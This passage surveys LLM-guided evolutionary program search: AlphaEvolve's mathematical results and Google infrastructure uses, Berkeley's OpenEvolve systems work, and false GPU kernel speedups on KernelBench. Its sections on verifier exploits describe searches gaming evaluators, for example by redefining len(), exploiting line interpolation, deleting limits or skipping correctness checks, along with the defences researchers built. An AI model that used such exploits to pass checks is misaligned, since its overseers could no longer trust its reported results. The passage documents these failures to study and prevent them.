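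They then switched to "search mode", in which each candidate is itself a search program. It receives the best arrangement found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. It is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One call to the language model can now produce a program that tests millions of arrangements. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do so later, so the final arrangement often comes from a sequence of programs. For the 16 points, search mode lowered the square of the best known ratio from 12.890 to 12.889.

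The programs from search mode are often hard to interpret, and a user who only wants the arrangement has no further need of them. Generalizer mode aims instead at a program that works for every size, and scores each candidate by its average over a range of sizes. One test was the classic problem of stacking $n$ identical blocks so that the top one reaches as far as possible over the edge of a table. The largest possible overhang, in block widths, is

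$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The prompt included the scoring code but left out most of the context. AlphaEvolve still produced a correct general program after one or two rounds. The problem is famous, so the model may have recognized it from the code. Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalized better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small sizes.

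### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The same method works for larger matrices made of blocks. Multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them, so researchers count only the multiplications.

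Number the 16 entries of the first matrix $a_i$, those of the second $b_j$, and those of the product $c_k$. A method with $R$ multiplications has the form

$$m_r=\Big(\sum_i u_{ri}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{rj}\,b_j\Big),\qquad c_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{rk}\,m_r$$

where the $u$, $v$ and $w$ are fixed numbers. It gives the right answer for all matrices exactly when

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}=T_{ijk}\quad\text{for all } i,j,k$$

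where $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the product $a_ib_j$ is one of the terms of $c_k$, and 0 otherwise. The array $T$ is a tensor, and the smallest $R$ for which a solution exists is its rank. For $R=48$, there are 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for the unknowns by gradient descent. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points on a set of matrix sizes. It scored the version by the lowest rank reached for each size and by the share of runs that reached it, so a version could score higher by making success more likely, even if it set no record. Across 15 mutations, the search added random noise, a penalty for large values, and a penalty that pulls the unknowns towards integers and half-integers.

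Gradient descent alone produces sums that are only close to 0 or 1, while an exact method needs them to equal 0 or 1. A tiny error does not show that an exact solution exists nearby, because some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily well by tensors of lower rank. A search could therefore exploit a score based on the size of the error. The evaluator instead rounded every unknown to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking whether the solution was valid.

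AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. An earlier DeepMind system had found one with 47 that works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but these do not work on blocks and so do not help with larger matrices. Among methods that do work on blocks, 49 had been the lowest number for 56 years, except in special number systems such as arithmetic modulo 2. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon converted AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational coefficients, which multiplies real matrices without complex arithmetic.

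Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, but it compounds when the method is applied recursively to the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For two 3×3 matrices it only matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

### Hits and misses on 67 problems

Unlike FunSearch's developers, Georgiev and colleagues report on all 67 problems they tried, including some they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Novikov and colleagues had earlier reported that, on a set of over 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the record in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the records it only matched are probably the best possible.

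| Quantity | Best other result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Exponent comparing a set of differences with a set of sums (higher is better) | 1.14465 before, 1.173077 since | 1.1584 |
| How closely a function's convolution with itself can resemble a flat block (higher is better) | 0.901564 | 0.961 |
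| Length of a balanced sequence of +1s and −1s (higher is better) | 1,160 | 380 |
| Lower bound on the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675 | 1.533 |

Some of AlphaEvolve's records were soon beaten. Two later papers raised the exponent in the third row, using methods closer to the original hand-made constructions. In the fourth row, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. A longer AlphaEvolve run then also switched to gradient-based methods and reached 0.961. In another problem, the goal is to split $N!$ into $N$ factors so that the smallest is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on an earlier program for 20 values of $N$. Integer programming later gave the exact answers, which AlphaEvolve had reached in 10 of the 20 cases.

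Other records have been harder to beat. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on a constant in additive combinatorics from 1.50992 to 1.5032, and the mathematician Damek Davis could not improve on the new bound with a range of other optimization methods.

One of AlphaEvolve's clearest failures was on the balanced sequence problem. Each term is +1 or −1, and the running total must stay between −2 and 2, even if you count only every second term, every third term, and so on. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve's progress slowed at 200 terms, and it reached 380 after the researchers suggested sequences with a multiplicative pattern. In another problem about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve did not find the best known example, a high-dimensional simplex, within a few hours. Both failures suggest that the search can miss an answer that depends on one specific idea, although neither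 run was long.

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures. This says little about the system, because a true conjecture has no counterexamples.

Some of the quickest successes probably owed more to the language model's knowledge than to the search. AlphaEvolve proposed a bell curve, the optimal function for the Hausdorff–Young inequality, within two rounds. The researchers made a problem about prime numbers harder by hiding what it was about. AlphaEvolve still found the Möbius function, the standard tool for such problems, but its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that nineteenth-century mathematicians had reached by the same method.

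In one case the search exposed a mistake by the researchers. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for all other pairs. When it failed to find them for some pairs, the researchers realized they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's zeros to add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

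Groups outside Google can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses another open-source system, OpenEvolve, to fill grids with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in 1s. It settles three cases by reaching upper bounds that others had already proved. In an 11 by 21 grid, for example, the maximum is 116. It also gives lower bounds for 41 open cases, but these are apparently the first explicit ones published, so there were no records to beat. In seven cases where the maximum was already known, OpenEvolve reached it in four. Each case cost less than $30.

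### From a pattern to a formal proof

A search can test a general construction on only a limited number of sizes, so a claim about all sizes needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a computer-checked proof for one problem, which is to make a Kakeya set as small as possible in a finite version of space. Each coordinate in this space is a whole number from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and all arithmetic is modulo $p$. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction.

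They used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the size of the space, over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with which one needs at most

$$\frac{1}{4}p^3+\frac{7}{8}p^2-\frac{1}{8}$$

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p=5$ this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so the improvement is slight.

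The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The last stage worked only because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction matched a published one except in a three-dimensional part of the space. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it may have been in the language model's training data.

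Another problem shows how tests on limited sizes can mislead. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of numbers modulo $p$ with few distinct sums and products. For primes near a billion, its sets did slightly better than the best known growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would not last as $p$ grew.

Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets. For every point $x$ in the space, a Nikodym set contains all the other points of some line through $x$. In a plane of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of $q\log q$ points. When $q$ is 10,201, $q^{3/2}$ is about 11 times as large as $q\log q$.

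The researchers repeated the run, adding to the prompt only that a set of the known size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually found several that matched the known bound. The hint, which did not describe a construction, may have led the language model to recall published sets of that size or to abandon an approach that could not reach the target. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

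In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising Nikodym set made of complicated surfaces. The researchers simplified it by hand and added a probabilistic argument, which improved on the best known bound. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote a separate paper about it.

### Exploits of the verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Many mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points, but an evaluator can check only some of those points. If a function has to be non-negative everywhere and the evaluator samples it at 1,000 points, a candidate can be negative between those points and still pass.

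Errors in the evaluator caused trouble from the first problem the researchers tried, which was to find a function whose score depended on an integral. The evaluator estimated the integral numerically, and the search always ended with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. On related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors.

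A more subtle exploit came from a problem about triangles in networks. The edge density of a network is the share of possible links that it contains, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density of a large network for each edge density. Each candidate supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted them as points on a graph of triangle density against edge density and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The objective was to minimise the area under these lines.

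Plotted against edge density, the lowest possible triangle density forms a series of arches, and a straight line between the two ends of an arch passes below it. The minimum is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at 2/3. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line gives 0.111, but no large network can go below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the area under the arches as possible, and its total area was smaller than the true minimum.

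All the networks in that solution were real, but the evaluator wrongly filled the gaps between them with straight lines. The researchers replaced the lines with a rule that is always valid: as the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it never rises more than three times as fast. Each network therefore gives an upper bound on the true curve to its left and right, and a score based on these bounds cannot fall below the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The researchers had noticed the exploit because someone had already proved the exact answer, but on an open problem, a score slightly better than the record could have been mistaken for a discovery.

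Cheap language models also caused trouble, since the search could exploit their unreliable answers. Even a small error rate matters when a search submits thousands of programs. If a model wrongly approves one in 1,000 faulty programs, it will approve about five out of 5,000, and the search will favour them.

Georgiev and colleagues blocked some exploits in advance. In the touching cylinders problem, the cylinders are infinitely long, so two nearly parallel ones can meet so far away that rounding errors hide a gap between them. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie inside a box of fixed size. For another problem, they wrote two verifiers, a fast one that used ordinary rounded arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions.

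### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Tao and his colleagues were unusually well placed to notice such errors because they worked closely with the system's developers. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how other mathematicians fared with the system. They spent nine months building a web interface with users inside Google, then gave 11 senior academics from the US and Europe access for three months. Some of the 11 rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, chose their own research problems, and could ask the developers for help in a shared channel. The researchers interviewed the participants after three to four weeks and analysed their messages and the records of every experiment.

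The participants created more than 2,300 experiments in total, an average of over 200 each, and several of them published papers on their results. A typical user started with short runs and changed the set-up repeatedly before beginning a run of several days.

An assistant turned each user's description of a problem into an initial program and an evaluator, which the user could test with little compute before starting the search. At this stage, a critique agent looked for weaknesses in the set-up. The agent was a language model with a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Users found it helpful. The researchers judged it effective against common exploits but acknowledged that the evidence for their tools is limited. The study had no comparison group without the agent.

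Exploits were still common. One user reported that a program had defined its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define a new type of list and choose the value that `len()` returns for it. If an evaluator uses `len()` to count the points in a solution, the program can make that count arbitrarily high. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator's code, but the evaluator had to handle an object that the candidate program had built. A random edit would be very unlikely to produce such a program, but a language model trained on code has many examples of custom types in its training data. Evaluators can prevent this exploit by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them there.

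Another user described some experiments where they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure but do not report how many of the 2,300 experiments had them.

Users kept rewriting their objectives, both to close loopholes and to give the search a score that reflected partial progress. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a space of many dimensions) as possible. The number of cuts was too coarse a score because it did not measure how close a failed attempt with fewer cuts had come to slicing every edge. The participant suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a solution slicing 99% of them may look nothing like one that slices them all. A developer proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete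 solutions while still favouring complete ones.

Partial credit of this kind changes what the search rewards, so it can create new exploits. Layzell had a similar problem when he rewarded strong signals to help his search find oscillators. The mathematicians dealt with such exploits partly by adding other scores as cross-checks, such as the best result with no violations.

Users also revised their objectives because they did not fully know what they wanted at the start. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking". A user might begin with a clear aim, such as packing as many spheres as possible around a central one, and discover only from the first results which constraints they had left unstated. Some let a run continue after it had found a good solution, hoping for a simpler one. Participants had no strict limits on computing, so they could learn by restarting. People who pay for each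 run might plan more carefully, or stop before they have found all the loopholes.

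## AlphaEvolve in Google's computing infrastructure

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of Google's computing systems: the rule that assigns jobs to machines, the division of large matrix multiplications into blocks, a circuit in Google's AI chips, and compiled code for running a language model. They used the same evolutionary loop as in mathematics, but with a different score and different safeguards for each task. One good object is enough to set a mathematical record, but code for a data centre has to work on cases nobody has seen yet, and a mistake in it can stop jobs or corrupt results.

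### Ranking machines in a data centre

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, by Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, reports that Google's Borg system runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Every job needs both processor (CPU) capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded, because no further job can use it. Assigning jobs to machines therefore resembles FunSearch's bin packing, except that each item has two sizes, its CPU and memory requirements.

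AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores one machine for one job, starting from the function Google was already using. Let $c$ be the share of the machine's free CPU capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved function is

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

As an example, take a job that needs 4 CPU cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines that could run it.

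| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free capacity | 8 cores, 32 GB | 5 cores, 64 GB |
| $c$ | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| $m$ | 16/32 = 0.5 | 16/64 = 0.25 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.31 + 3.2) = −4.56 |
| Left after the job starts | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 core, 48 GB |

Machine A scores higher, and it would still have room for a second identical job. Machine B would be left with 48 GB of memory and a single core, so much of that memory might be stranded. The last two terms of the formula account for most of the difference in score. Their sum is 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and it grows without limit as one share becomes larger relative to the other.

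The first two terms favour emptier machines. A machine with 40 free cores and 160 GB of free memory would score −2.2, while a machine that the job filled exactly would score −4, even though an exact fit leaves no resources stranded. Novikov and colleagues do not explain why the formula suits Google's jobs, but favouring emptier machines may help because jobs' needs fluctuate. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg (2015)*, a summary of the Borg paper, notes that packing machines as tightly as possible works badly for jobs with bursts of activity.

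Borg first finds the machines that are available and have room for a job. This function only ranks those machines, and Borg weighs the ranking alongside other objectives. The job goes to a machine that can run it whatever number the function returns, so Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". A function that chose a machine directly could send a job to one without enough memory.

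A bad ranking could still waste capacity, so the team also tested the formula's performance. During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. The team then tested the formula on recent workloads held out from the search, where it outperformed the one in use, and deployed it across the whole fleet. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, but do not describe how they took those measurements. The formula is tailored to Google's mix of jobs, so another company might gain less from it, or nothing.

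The team had considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network for these decisions. They preferred the evolved code because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can use a pocket calculator to work out the formula's score for any machine, but can't easily trace a neural network's output through its many weights.

### Tile sizes and the time it takes to train Gemini

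The second task concerned a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. The matrices are too large for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles and works on a few at a time. To multiply two $n\times n$ matrices with square tiles of side $b$, a simple version has to load about

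$$\frac{2n^3}{b}$$

numbers from slower memory. For $n=4{,}096$, increasing $b$ from 128 to 256 cuts this from about 1.07 billion to 0.54 billion. But larger tiles may not fit, and the best size also depends on the chip, the compiler and the operations before and after the multiplication.

Engineers had to choose tile sizes either by running an automatic tuner, which interrupts their work and has to run again for every new matrix shape, or by spending months writing a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule in days. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. Tile size affects how the chip divides up the work but not the mathematical operation it performs, so here too a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make its result wrong.

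Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and held out the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. They do not report a separate speedup for the held-out shapes.

Gemini had thus helped to speed up its own training, but further work on this kernel could add only a limited gain. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. A 1% overall saving then implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would save only about 5%, so larger savings have to come from other components.

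If each round of improvement cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or more than 30 years at one round every six months. Progress would be much faster if each round improved many components at once. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round takes months. A 1% reduction still saves a lot of money on a very large training run, but it is a small step towards a system that rapidly improves itself.

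### A circuit and a compiler's output

In the other two tasks, the search had more ways to introduce errors. In one, AlphaEvolve edited a description, in the standard hardware language Verilog, of an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimized this description heavily. The objectives were to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption.

AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of a TPU arithmetic circuit that removed unnecessary bits. A circuit that reserves 20 bits for the product of two 8-bit numbers, for example, wastes four, because the product is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. An arithmetic circuit that is wrong for even a few inputs would be disastrous in a finished chip, where it can't be patched. Google therefore required verification that the final circuit still did the same job, and TPU designers confirmed the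 change.

The software that later turns the Verilog into a physical layout independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve's rewrite may therefore have made no difference to the finished chip, although finding the saving earlier can still help designers. The example is good evidence that AlphaEvolve can make a valid edit to real hardware code, but it does little to show that the edit was valuable.

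The last task was to speed up the attention mechanism of a model that Google runs on GPUs at large scale. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's intermediate code, which exists mainly for debugging and isn't normally changed by hand. Its changes made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

Any of these edits could have changed the results. The evaluator compared every candidate's output with the original code's output on random inputs, but such a test can easily miss rare errors. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Researchers using weaker checks in kernel searches have reported large speedups that turned out to be false.

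### Later results and a commercial service

Google's later announcements mostly add new applications. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache in two days, work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, a Google database, it reduced write amplification (the amount of data the database physically writes for each unit it receives) by 20%. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%.

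Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describes a circuit in the new TPUs as counterintuitive yet efficient. It is unclear from the announcement whether this is the 2025 rewrite. The announcement includes no figures for the circuit's area or power, and no new figure for Gemini's training time. When Google first offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the original figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%.

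AlphaEvolve opened to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. As *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains, customers provide a program and an evaluator as usual, but run the evaluator themselves, on any computer. Google's service sends them new versions of the program, and they return only the scores. Customers are therefore responsible for finding flaws in their own evaluators.

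The announcement includes many results from customers:

- FM Logistic improved the routes its staff take through a warehouse by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 km of travel a year.
- Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after a search through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.
- Coolblue, an online shop, cut the error of its 28-day sales forecast by over 5%. Its score combined accuracy over the first week with accuracy over the whole period, and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand.

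These testimonials show that the method is useful outside Google, but they come from a product launch. Google chose the customers, and the post includes no failed projects. Some of the claims also need checking. For example, a laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The laboratory may not have supplied the literature, but the formula was probably in Gemini's training data.

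### Systems research at Berkeley

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who study computer systems such as databases, networks and schedulers, give a fuller account that includes failures and exploits. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems suit program evolution because researchers can usually measure a new algorithm's performance by running it in a simulator. Students tried 11 tasks in the summer of 2025, mainly with OpenEvolve, the open-source system that also produced the bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers. Each search cost at most about $20.

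| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renting cheap, interruptible cloud machines in one region | Best published policy | 7% higher savings on average |
| The same in several regions | The researchers' own extension of that policy | 26% lower cost |
| Spreading a language model's work across GPUs | Unpublished code from a leading AI company | 5 times faster, equally even spread |
| Reordering tables to speed up language-model queries | Best published algorithm | 3 times faster, similar benefit |
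| Ordering database transactions as they arrive | Best published algorithm | The same algorithm |
| Ordering transactions known in advance | The same published algorithm | 34% shorter schedule |
| Sending data between clouds | Best published algorithm | The same cost |
| Compressing a model's weights | Hand-written method | Tuned constants, no new idea |

The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. Its summary table gives a twofold speedup for the GPU task and a 20% improvement for transactions known in advance. The 34% is also partly due to an easier problem, because the published algorithm has to work quickly and without knowing every operation beforehand.

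The GPU task shows what kind of improvement the search made. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Popular experts can overload the GPUs they run on, so the system regularly copies them and redistributes the work. A standard open-source program goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and puts each one on the GPU with the least work so far. This loop took 540 milliseconds.

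OpenEvolve replaced the loop with a zigzag. If eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs, the program assigns the first four experts to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four from GPU 4 back to GPU 1. Every GPU ends up with a load of 9, and the program never has to compare the GPUs' loads. The new program took 3.7 milliseconds, against 19.6 for the company's code, which already used a zigzag. Cheng and colleagues think that code was not in the language models' training data, since it was never public. The training data could still have included the pattern from elsewhere, because many sports leagues use it when teams take turns to pick players.

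In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the work more systematically on ten tasks. They combined three open-source search systems with two language models and ran each combination three times. The best program for the GPU task was now 13 times faster than the company's code. But on average, all six combinations did worse than the published algorithm at sending data between clouds, and four of the six did worse at renting machines in one region.

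Some programs borrowed ideas from distant fields. To decide how many copies of each expert to make, one program used a method that the United States once used to divide seats in Congress among the states. The method rounds every share down, then gives the remaining seats to the states with the largest remainders. The researchers describe one stalled search that found this method only after they added a hint about proportional allocation, so the model's broad knowledge did not always produce such connections unaided.

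### Evaluator advice and limits on edits

In the first Berkeley study, a language model classified 420 records of failed attempts. About a third involved programs that would not run or used too many resources, and about half involved searches that had stopped making progress. The rest included programs that ignored constraints, fitted the test cases too closely or exploited the evaluator.

One program exploited the GPU task by giving no weight to 97% of the experts, which produced an excellent balance. The researchers then required at least one copy of each expert. In general, they recommend testing on varied workloads, keeping some cases for validation, scoring correctness and robustness as well as speed, and adding tests designed to catch cheating. They also recommend evaluating programs in stages, which AlphaEvolve supports.

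Giving the language model more feedback did not always improve the results. On the task of renting machines, the search cut costs by 7.7% when the model was given only the overall score, by 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it was given a detailed breakdown of every case. The researchers attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting.

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of editing marked sections. In a task about placing language models on GPUs, one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In a task about sending data between clouds, another rewrite left some of the data unsent, which appeared to cut costs by 90%. The researchers recommend starting with restricted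 edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

Restricting edits protects the code that enforces the rules, but the rules still have to cover everything that matters. A program could ignore 97% of the experts by returning a bad allocation, without changing any protected code. Google's scheduler has a stronger safeguard because Borg excludes unsuitable machines before the evolved function runs, and the function can only rank the rest. This design prevents one important class of the side effects that Drexler wanted objectives to penalize.

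This kind of safety limits what the search can find. AlphaEvolve could not have discovered a better way to decide which machines are suitable, or a benefit from moving jobs already running. The attention kernel needed changes to the computation itself, so Google had to rely on tests and human experts.

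## GPU kernel optimization and false speedups

Many other groups now use automatic methods to optimize kernels for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of small calculations at once. As in AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, each kernel carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most AI researchers never write kernels, because they use PyTorch, a library that calls ready-made ones. Specialists write new ones, often in CUDA, chipmaker NVIDIA's programming platform.

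A good kernel often saves time by moving less data. Suppose a network adds two lists of $n$ numbers and then replaces every negative sum with zero. With a separate kernel for each step, the addition reads $2n$ numbers and writes $n$, and the second step reads $n$ and writes $n$, for a total of $5n$ transfers. A single "fused" kernel reads $2n$ and writes $n$, for a total of $3n$. If memory traffic is the bottleneck, the fused kernel takes 60% of the time and gives the same answer.

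Two prominent projects in 2025 measured large GPU kernel speedups that turned out to be false, even though kernel optimization looks like an ideal narrow objective. The kernel's output has to match a trusted reference and its running time has to fall, and a computer can check both. The finished kernel does only one operation, which suits Drexler's idea of a bounded task.

### How KernelBench keeps score

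Both projects used *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 tasks covering 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. In each task, a language model has to write a faster replacement for PyTorch code that takes an input of fixed shape.

The evaluator runs both versions on five sets of random numbers and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It then times each version 100 times and divides the average time of the original by that of the replacement to get the speedup. Over $N$ tasks, the main measure is

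$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i>p\big)$$

which is the share of tasks where the replacement is correct and more than $p$ times as fast. In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks at the first attempt. Feedback helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of the operation sequences at first, and on 72% after ten rounds with error messages and timing data.

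No general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output, so the evaluator has to compare them on sample inputs. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by testing 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 kernels that passed all five tests also passed all 100, and the 19 with wrong values failed every time. This suggests that five inputs are enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but not that they catch rare exploits, which a long search can find even if a sample of 100 kernels contains none.

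### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced on 20 February 2025. Language models first rewrite PyTorch code in a simpler form and then translate it into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search tries to speed up this kernel over ten generations of four candidates each. The prompt includes up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and measurements of where running time is spent. The system sometimes asks the model to combine kernels that use different techniques. It also keeps an archive of finished kernels and shows the model those from similar tasks.

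Some of the improvements were ordinary good engineering. On ResNet18, an image network, the translated kernel was 1.04 times as fast as PyTorch. The search fused an addition with the step that sets negative numbers to zero, then made better use of the chip's fast memory, which raised the speed to 1.44 times that of PyTorch.

The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and 1.34× on all 250. But the largest speedups got the attention, with the paper highlighting three tasks at about 57×, 84× and 85×, and one news report carrying the headline *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

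Outside readers tested the published kernels, and a user called @main_horse found that some were exploits. In its correction of 22 February, reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana said the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let a kernel skip the correctness check. The company apologized, strengthened its evaluator and promised to revise the paper.

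Publishing the kernels made this quick correction possible, but it also risked passing exploits on to other models. Sakana had released about 30,000 kernels, 17,481 of them labelled correct, and suggested that others train language models on them. Any exploits labelled correct would have been used in that training as examples of good kernels.

### Correct answers to defective tasks

Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported a broader problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an improved version of the system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that are not whole networks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

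All three highlighted tasks from February were on the compromised list. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and uses standard matrix multiplication. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 69 billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. The new system's kernel instead scaled each row of the other matrix, which takes 17 million multiplications, and ran 51 times as fast as the reference.

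That kernel is correct for every input and useful to anyone running the slow code. Ouyang and colleagues had listed a similar one among their most interesting results. But a competent programmer would probably write it on a first try, so the large speedup mostly reflects how inefficient the reference code is. Comparisons between architecture searches and weak random baselines had the same problem.

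The second task performs a long calculation and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each list in this task contains only one number, so softmax always returns 1, whatever the earlier steps produce. The winning kernel used the constant 1 and was 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. More test inputs would not have exposed this flaw in the task, because the kernel's answers are correct.

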